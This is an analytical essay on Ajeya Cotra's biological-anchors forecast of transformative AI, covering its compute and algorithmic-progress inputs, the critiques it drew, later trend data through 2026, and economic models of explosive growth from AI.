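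A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reverses two of Cotra's weights, listing the short-horizon anchor at 15% and the long-horizon anchor at 20%.

These weights are the most subjective part of the forecast, as Cotra admitted to Filan. To check how much they mattered, she gave every anchor the same weight. The probability of transformative AI within 30 years barely changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed a lot. She was most confident in the median, but Open Philanthropy's decisions depended more on the early years, where the forecast was more sensitive to her judgement.

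### From computation to a calendar year

To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra started from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained leading models published from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to perform as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On average, the requirement halved every 16 months.

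Cotra assumed slower progress. The requirement would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. Researchers who work on image recognition can test each idea directly on images, but no transformative model existed to test ideas on, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also require progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement.

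She also assumed that by 2100 the requirement could fall at most 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

Cotra forecast that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every two and a half years, until a dollar bought 10^24 FLOP. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025, a thousand times what AlphaStar had cost. After that, she expected spending to double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. According to Epoch AI, she based the 1% limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

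The medium-horizon anchor shows how all this produces a date. The calculation below uses a central value for each input.

- The brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so the model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.
- Dividing by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.
- The number of samples is 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14.
- Each sample lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so the model needs 2 × 10^19 subjective seconds of experience. That is more than 600 billion years.
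- At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra used a full probability distribution for each input, and her median requirement was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Her spreadsheet starts with the requirement at that level in 2025. The table tracks it from there, assuming US output of $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
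|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The budget reaches the 1% limit in about 2042, and the affordable amount passes the requirement between 2044 and 2045. In Cotra's spreadsheet, the trends slow gradually as they approach their limits, so the date is slightly later. The same arithmetic gives about 2029 for the lifetime anchor, about 2037 for the short-horizon anchor, about 2044 for the genome anchor, about 2063 for the long-horizon anchor and the late 2070s for the evolution anchor.

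The limits on progress can matter as much as its speed. If the medium-horizon requirement halved every 16 months, as it did in image recognition, the date would be less than a year earlier, because the requirement would stop falling in 2038, when it reached the limit of a 1,000-fold reduction. Without that limit, the date would be about 2041.

### The forecast and Cotra's doubts about it

Cotra's model, combining all the anchors, put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. She rounded this median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her estimate of the probability by 2036 was about 15%, somewhat above Karnofsky's 10%.

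Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future and too low for the distant future. Even if a company could pay for the computation, it might lack suitable data or training environments, or run into regulation. Over several decades, researchers would probably find routes to transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She told Filan that her own distribution was therefore somewhat wider than the model's, and she described herself as uncertain between about 10 and 80 years.

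The model also leaves out how long training would take. Some steps have to happen one after another, however many chips a company owns, which slows training more when a single sample lasts for years. Cotra expected that a long-horizon model would have to process thousands of inputs a second for training to finish in a reasonable time. She thought this could be feasible for the anchors that need less compute but was unsure about the long-horizon and evolution anchors. She didn't look closely at training time because it would mainly delay the later dates in the forecast.

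Cotra released the report in September 2020 in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she described the estimates as "very much in flux". She had written most of the report before July, hadn't fully dealt with the feedback since then, and warned that it might contain errors. She asked readers not to spread its charts on social media. Along with her best guess, she published conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet and a template in which readers could enter their own numbers.

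Cotra focused on how much computation a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* repeats her statement that she spent relatively little time on algorithmic progress, prices and spending. In the medium-horizon example, those three inputs have to close a roughly 75-million-fold gap between 2025 and 2045.

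## How the biological anchors forecast was criticised and how it fared

Critics of Cotra's forecast mostly disputed the anchors, especially whether the brain is any guide to how much compute it takes to build AI. But her largest error turned out to be badly underestimating how fast better methods would reduce the compute needed for training.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach through an imaginary conversation. It starts in 1988 with Moravec, who had estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010 because he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by then. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

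Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could only graph the growth of computing power, so he had no way to work out when the hardware would be enough.

Cotra had fixed the most obvious fault in Moravec's forecast by including the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought she had kept the underlying mistake of assuming that AIs and brains use resources in comparable ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know something about how bodies use food and how chips use electricity. Yudkowsky thought they would also reject the comparison of computation if they knew as much about how brains and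 future AIs compute. Cotra's range of anchors and wide distributions didn't reassure him, because he thought the anchors addressed the wrong question and averaging them wouldn't correct that.

Yudkowsky also expected that, over three decades, researchers would find a method that needed less computing power before anyone trained a brain-sized network in the way Cotra described. Cotra had allowed for better methods by halving the training requirement every two to three years, but Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past and didn't believe the result. At that rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 50 times more computing power could have used 2006 methods to match any AI of 2021. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks with more than a few layers. This was the most useful part of his critique,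 because it concerned a number that people could check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, as Cotra did in 2020 when she put it in 2050.

Yudkowsky was less clear about what to believe instead. He called the anchors uninformative but also said Cotra's date was too late, and it's hard to see how a meaningless estimate can be wrong in a known direction. He conceded some of this in the dialogue and said he held the two views for separate reasons. He declined to name a median of his own, but admitted that his behaviour seemed to imply one well before 2050.

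### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied on 23 December 2021, and MIRI lists his reply with its researchers' AI debates from that autumn. He read Cotra's forecast as an estimate of when one very expensive way to build transformative AI would become affordable, not a prediction of how people would build it. He argued that if this route works, people should have transformative AI by about then, whether they use it or find something cheaper, and that a new paradigm could only bring the date forward. Cotra made the same argument in her report, but she treated her result as a central estimate rather than an upper limit because other things might cause delays.

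The limit is useful only if the expensive route would work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky really disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at a level not far beyond GPT-3's. Karnofsky didn't think the exact GPT design would be enough either, but he considered something close to it, refined over decades, a strong contender. He also saw little reason to be confident that a new paradigm would arrive by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade.

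Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about evolution for similar reasons. Yudkowsky considered the amount of computation that evolution used irrelevant. Karnofsky thought it was a reasonable, though very high, upper limit on the computation needed, because human engineers could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. One reader objected that evolution and human researchers search so differently that someone would first have to show a connection between them. Karnofsky replied that this difference doesn't rebut the guess that the cleverer process will need no more computation.

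As for the 20 watts, Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation was a much better basis for a forecast. This is a good answer, but it makes biology less important. Computation is informative mainly because AI has improved as people used more of it, and the brain is only used to guess how far along that trend they have to go.

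Karnofsky also doubted Platt's law. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used Cotra's analysis and arrived at 15 years or less. Matthew Barnett, who had collected past forecasts, thought they roughly confirmed the law. But a straight line fitted to all of them implied that Cotra would name a date more than 30 years away. Removing every prediction for a date after 2100, an admittedly arbitrary cut, made the law fit better and left a median forecast of 25 years.

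Moravec's forecast may also have been better than Yudkowsky suggested. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano called Yudkowsky's reading of Moravec uncharitable. Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030, and Christiano thought he was predicting large effects from AI somewhere between those dates. Another reader found that Moravec had predicted "human equivalence in 40 years" in his 1988 book, which would be 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, looked through the book and thought that the 40 years referred to the power of a personal computer. Karnofsky considered even 2010 to 2020 an impressive guess for 1988, when most people would have said that AI was far off.

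### Arguments about the inputs

Other critics accepted that computation was worth forecasting but disagreed about how to forecast it. In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended Cotra's emphasis on computation. He thought that hardware probably explained more of the progress in AI than growth in the number of researchers did, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the field's history and the number of researchers by only a few.

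Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI safety, doubted that more hardware could make up for old methods. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computation only up to a limit, and that new methods mainly raise that limit. Kosoy replied that the methods of 2020 might soon reach theirs. If they did, she saw no reason why the computation needed to train a brain-sized network with them should predict how much their replacements would need.

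Christiano had some evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut that budget far more, by well over a thousandfold. But software mattered much more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old programs would hardly have reached that level on any amount of hardware.

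The same problem affects the study by Hernandez and Brown that Cotra used to estimate algorithmic progress. Measuring how much less compute later methods need to match an old model misses much of their value, because they also let people do things the old methods couldn't do with any reasonable amount of compute. Yudkowsky had pointed to the same gap with his test using the methods of 2006.

Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework but changed the numbers. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, while Cotra put the chance at about 50%. He also gave less weight than she did to the anchors that assume a network the size of a human brain. He later recalled going through her spreadsheet, setting each input to the value he thought right, and getting a median of about 2030.

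The same spreadsheet could give 2030 or 2050, depending on who filled it in. Karnofsky regarded this as a strength, because people who disagreed about dates could find out which inputs they disagreed about. Readers who remembered only "2050" got little of that benefit. Yudkowsky suspected that people adjusted the inputs until the date seemed reasonable, which can be true even if Karnofsky was also right.

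The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that most of the spreadsheet hardly mattered. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Nostalgebraist saw the model as a wrapper around the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's calculation of a date from this one was still useful. But he agreed that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing that another such input, Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, came mainly from a single paper on image classifiers.

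Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident. Cotra had spread the training requirement over some 22 orders of magnitude but used fixed values for how fast computing would get cheaper and methods would improve. Small errors in a growth rate become large over time. If better methods make computation 3 times as effective each year, instead of 1.3 times, the difference after 20 years is nearly 20-million-fold. That exceeds the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, which she had considered at length. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that methods would improve faster than she assumed, although he had two more years of data.

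### Cotra's update of August 2022

In August 2022 Cotra published a revised forecast that moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and roughly doubled her probabilities for the near future.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 report | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2050 | About 50% | 60% |

By her calculation, the change in the 2036 figure implied that what she had learned in two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

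Her main reason was that she had set a lower threshold. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. She now thought automating most of the work of AI researchers would be enough. If people were ten years of work away from building an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one year.

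This also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons mainly because of meta-learning, the ability to learn new skills as quickly as a person, and by 2022 she had seen little sign that anyone could cheaply train a model to do this. But an AI that mainly writes code for AI research might not need this ability, because developers can train it on the enormous amount of existing code. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of about one second rather than the 32 seconds at the centre of her short-horizon anchor.

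Other changes also shortened Cotra's forecast. She found that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She expected profitable AI products to attract more money and researchers, and early AI systems to help with the research, neither of which her smooth trends had included. Deep learning had also gone two years without stalling, and models had improved on several benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted.

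One discovery instead pushed Cotra's forecast later, at least by her own accounting. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that training data should grow in direct proportion to model size, whereas Cotra had assumed it should grow in proportion to size raised to the power 0.8. She had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation. A reader found this strange, because the study had shown developers how to get good results with less computation, and they could still use the old method if they preferred it. The objection seems right, unless one is confident that AI has to be as large as a brain.

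Readers also questioned the shape of the new forecast. The probability of transformative AI rose by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the following decade. Cotra explained that spending on training was growing quickly from a low level and couldn't keep up that pace for ever. If companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on models in the 2040s without having reached transformative AI, they would struggle to keep increasing the amount. Another reader pointed out that governments might regulate AI, and that a resulting 20-year delay would matter more than most of the inputs she had modelled.

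A reader also asked, with good reason as events showed, whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had apparently seen newer data in which it doubled every year.

Cotra warned that her numbers were volatile and that she might be biased in either direction. She had a reason to revise them too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier work look worse. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

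### What happened to the inputs

Alexander's 2026 essay compares the forecast with what happened. He took his figures from John Crox's 2025 report card, which used data from Epoch AI. Each number in the table is a yearly growth factor. The forecast for training compute follows from his other two forecast figures.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
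| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Alexander considers Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of computation close to correct, which is impressive given that she wrote before the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies training their models for longer, but most of the error in her forecast comes from algorithmic progress.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10^34, eleven orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows at a constant 3.6 times a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude annually and would close that gap in about 20 years, which means 2040 counting from 2020. At a constant 10.7 times a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude annually and would close the gap in a little under 11 years, which means 2031.

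The faster rate also makes the choice of anchor less important. In Cotra's forecast, the dates for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors were 26 years apart. The two anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude in compute, and effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would cover that gap in less than seven years.

But constant growth by a factor of 3.6 a year gives a date ten years before Cotra's median, so it can't fully explain her forecast. She expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and had capped the total compute that better methods could save. In the worked example for the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 2.5 a year from 2025 to 2045.

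In the worked example, raising algorithmic progress to Epoch's rate of a factor of three a year leaves the date at about 2044, because better methods reach Cotra's 1,000-fold limit on savings in a little over six years. This conflicts with Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the dates people consider likely today. At Epoch's rate, researchers gained a factor of about 700 between 2020 and 2026, so Cotra seems to have underestimated both how fast methods would improve and how far they could go.

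In Crox's calculation, faster growth in effective compute explained only part of the shift to earlier dates. He revised Davidson's later model of takeoff, which builds on Cotra's, by raising annual growth from about 2.5 times to about 12 times. The new growth rates alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get a date in the 2020s, he also had to cut the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, which he justified by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his overall average was 2030.

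Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's numbers, but about half of the change came from Crox's judgement of what existing systems could do. Crox admits that this judgement is hard to ground in data, and it is a different kind of evidence from anything in Cotra's report. By 2025 a forecaster could extrapolate from how much useful work AI was doing, without using a biological anchor.

Effective compute also cannot grow tenfold a year indefinitely. Crox expected that after about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to stay on the trend, so he built a slowdown into his central scenario.

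### Other people's forecasts

Cotra's errors look smaller beside those of some other forecasts. In 2022, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, predicted far lower training costs than she had. She had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which must have seemed extravagant when the most expensive runs cost a few million dollars.

*Updating my AI timelines*, an essay written after ChatGPT came out, describes another attempt to fit a model to the evidence. Its author got a median of 2037 for transformative AI but didn't have much confidence in the result. The author's earlier model had forecast human-level language models by 2030, but the author had distrusted it because some problems with language seemed especially hard. After using ChatGPT, the author thought these problems were no harder than others on which language models were already making progress,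 and regretted not trusting the earlier model more.

Yudkowsky's record is harder to score because he gave few numbers. Alexander mentioned in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. In 2026 that date looks much better than a median of 2050, but Yudkowsky's earlier dates look worse. In 1999, aged about 20, he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human control, and he once wore a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". He mentions both in his dialogue and says that he has since changed his reasoning.

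### Did Yudkowsky win the argument?

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date and mostly wrong about the reason. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Deep learning did succeed quickly, and by February 2026 no new paradigm had replaced it. More computation was still producing better models in a fairly predictable way.

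A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that month that there had been an important change after all. From 2024, companies built models that reason at length before they answer, which let the companies improve results by using more computation on each question. On one estimate, GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic thought this was exactly the sort of development Yudkowsky had warned about. Another reader disagreed, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person and so can't replace growth in training for long.

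Yudkowsky seems to deserve some credit for saying that even a modest change within deep learning could upset Cotra's calculation if it saved enough computation. His guess that GPT-style models would stall soon after GPT-3 has held up badly, though companies also added new kinds of training rather than relying on size alone.

The LessWrong critic also defended Yudkowsky's view of the method. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel, but only if every guess is roughly right. The product of five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. The critic took Cotra's evolution anchor, which mostly counts the nervous systems of tiny worms, as a sign that her guesses had lost touch with reality. Alexander had pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the forecast barely changes without them. The critic compared this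 to an economist forecasting growth by averaging in the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens.

This is funny but not quite fair. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight. The inputs that went wrong were ordinary extrapolations of technical trends, unrelated to worms or brains, and she could have improved them with more research.

### The forecast in late 2026

By late 2026 most of the evidence pointed to still earlier dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached 27 hours on a new,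 harder set of tasks.

Cotra's horizon lengths concern feedback during training, whereas time horizons measure the length of the jobs a trained model can do. Alexander confuses the two when he argues that her shortest anchor must be wrong because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and aren't yet AGI. Companies train language models largely on a very short horizon, the next word, yet these models can do work that takes people many hours. If anything, this suggests that Cotra gave short horizons too little weight.

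Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development when its time horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. If METR's trend continues, models' time horizon will grow from 27 hours to a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, in nine or ten months, and will reach three months of work in early 2028. The comparison is loose, because success on METR's tasks may not carry over to real projects.

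The project's own forecast is similar. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all its authors considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The milestone they forecast is close to the lower bar Cotra adopted in 2022, but differs from the tenfold increase in economic growth she used in 2020.

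Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are also higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold a year, twice the rate Alexander used. Combined with his figure for training compute, this would close the gap of eleven orders of magnitude in about eight years, or by 2028. Researchers measure algorithmic progress in different ways, so the exact date deserves little weight, but all of these rates are far above what Cotra assumed.

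None of this proves her median wrong yet, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and the world economy isn't growing ten times as fast. Her model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030. If it does, that alone won't refute her forecast, but the early years mattered most to Open Philanthropy's decisions.

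## Whether AI could bring explosive economic growth

Cotra gave roughly even odds that by about 2050 AI would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. In the countries with the most advanced technology, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and computers and the internet didn't noticeably speed it up. If economists have good grounds to expect growth to continue at that rate until 2100, Cotra's forecast is wrong.

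Two of Open Philanthropy's reports addressed this question. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) looked for a pattern in the past 12,000 years of growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used economic theory to judge whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They start in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. This is 4 million people times $400 each, roughly the least a person can live on for a year. By 2019 the figure was $74 trillion. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output rose mainly because the population grew, and the early figures are essentially guesses about population.

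An economy that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. The world economy probably took thousands of years over its early doublings and only 19 years over the latest. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+B)

Y is output, dY/dt is the rate at which it rises, and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of a × Y^B, which is constant if B is zero and rises with output if B is above zero.

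Suppose B is 1, so that the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years, so output becomes infinite by then. With a smaller positive B, this happens later.

Roodman's fitted curve has a B of about 0.56, judging by the values he gives for its last few years, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Counting from 2019, output on this curve doubles in nine years, then in six, four, three and two, and becomes infinite in 2047. It passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

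In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the same sort of curve to world population. On that curve, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

A smooth curve also leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added a random term, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. Random shocks continually push output up or down, and their effects last because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. He then simulated twenty alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

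He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. This estimate accounts for random shocks but assumes that the fitted equation is correct, which is the main thing to doubt.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above the median simulation. All four data points since 1990 are unusually low compared with their simulations. If the model were right, actual output would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Instead, growth was faster than the model predicted during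 the industrial revolution and has been slower than it predicted lately.

Davidson estimated that models of this type implied the world economy should have been growing at about 7% a year when he wrote, but growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years. Roodman's curve implies nearly 9% by 2026. Davidson built an alternative in which growth still accelerates but starts from the observed rate. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, moving the first year of 30% growth from 2043 in Roodman's model to the 2080s.

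Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, again finds a median date of 2047, and contrasts this with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Roodman's equation has a basis in standard growth theory, which produces it under one extra assumption. In the simplest version, output is Y = A × K, where A is technology and K is all other inputs, such as workers, machines and skills. If you double K, you have two copies of the same economy and twice the output. The second copy can use the existing technology, because any number of factories can use an idea at once. If you also double A, each copy produces twice as much.

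In Roodman's example, A and K both start at 1, so output is 1. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each, and output becomes 2 × 2 = 4. In the next generation they have four times as much to invest, so A and K each rise by 4, to 6, and output becomes 36. In the third generation, A and K each rise by 36, to 42, and output reaches 1,764. If a generation lasts 25 years, output doubles about every 12 years in the first, every 8 in the second and every 4.5 in the third.

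The standard textbook model of growth, which won Robert Solow a Nobel prize, rules out this result by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy is. That gives steady growth, but it doesn't explain where technology comes from, and it ignores that richer societies spend more on research. When Roodman let output be invested in technology and labour as well as machines, his simulated economies either grew explosively or withered away.

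Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. The time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule that out, though output could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up to his model, the explosion turned almost at once into a collapse. He therefore reads the projection of infinite output in 2047 only as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and could shoot up or crash.

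### How the feedback broke around 1880

Davidson attributed the slow growth of recent decades to falling birth rates, which is a better explanation than bad luck. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880 this stopped working in the richest countries. People there had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory implies.

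Some of the evidence for the older feedback comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Ranking them by level of technology in 1500 gives the same order as ranking them by population at the start. The two orders would match by chance once in 120 times. But the more populous regions were also much larger, with more kinds of plants, animals and minerals, so population may not be the whole reason.

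Most research on very long-run growth describes a single jump around the industrial revolution, with no steady acceleration before it. Davidson thought the ancient data were too poor to show whether growth had jumped or accelerated steadily. He added that anyone who believes in jumps still has to explain why there won't be another.

Davidson gave about 75% weight to theories in which the supply of new ideas since 1880 has depended on a growing number of researchers, each of whom finds it harder to make progress. These theories imply that as population growth slows over this century, the number of researchers will grow more slowly too, and so will the economy.

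AI could restore the feedback if it replaced human labour. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. A company could then use its profits to build more workers, some of which would do research. More output would again lead to more minds, without the 20 years it takes to raise a person.

Ideas are getting harder to find, which might seem to ruin this argument. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a neat condition for when it doesn't. They write output as:

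Y = A × K^β

Here K is capital, including any AI, and β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when people put 1% more into research. If output rises by 1% and people invest the gain in both capital and research, output then rises by a further β + r per cent. Growth accelerates if β + r is more than 1, because each round of growth is bigger than the last, and fades if β + r is less than 1, because each round is smaller.

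The best estimate of r for the United States is about 0.32, from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This is a pessimistic estimate, since it implies that once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes more than eight times as much research effort. Capital earns about 30% of US income, which puts β near 0.3, so r + β is about 0.62 and growth doesn't become explosive. If AI can do all the work, β is close to 1 and r + β is about 1.32. Any β above 0.68 would be enough for explosive growth.

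This calculation is the core of the economic case, and it holds up well. But the case rests on the large assumption that β equals 1, which isn't met by AI that does half of all jobs. Most of the disagreement among economists is about what happens short of full automation.

### Objections from history

One objection to explosive growth is that no country has ever grown faster than about 10% a year, even when it was catching up with richer ones by copying their technology. Davidson replied that the same argument would have failed in 1750, when growth had never passed 0.3% a year, because it later reached 3%. Growth took some 6,000 years to rise tenfold from 0.03% to 0.3%, and more than 150 years to rise tenfold again to 3%, so another tenfold rise within 80 years, to 30%, would continue the pattern of each rise taking less time.

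In his review of the report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones thought these ratios misleading because they depend on how slow ancient growth was, which nobody knows. If it was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History reliably shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Jones thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. Living standards would double every two and a half years and be about 1,000 times higher after 25 years, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation.

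Davidson agreed that the ratio was shaky and said he would rely on it less. He still thought that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3%. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it sounds absurd, but it gives no reason to expect growth that fast.

The lack of any acceleration so far is better evidence. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for whether information technology was leading the US economy towards explosive growth, such as whether capital was taking a rising share of income. On data up to 2014, five tests showed no such movement, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would come around 2100. This made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century. He was unsure how far ahead of explosive growth such figures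 would start to change.

Surveyed economists were more sceptical than he was. In the most thorough survey he could find, they expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. The survey showed them data only from 1900 on and did not mention advanced AI.

### Tasks that resist automation

The main theoretical objection to explosive growth is that tasks machines can't do would limit it. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, the number of sandwiches is limited by how fast the person works, however fast the machines become. Similarly, as people get better at producing something, it shrinks as a share of the economy, and most of the economy ends up being things they are still bad at producing. Agriculture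 was once about half of US output and is now a couple of per cent, because food became so cheap. Jones mentions a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily people swap one product for another. If it is 0.5, a 10% fall in a product's relative price leads people to buy only about 5% more of it relative to others.

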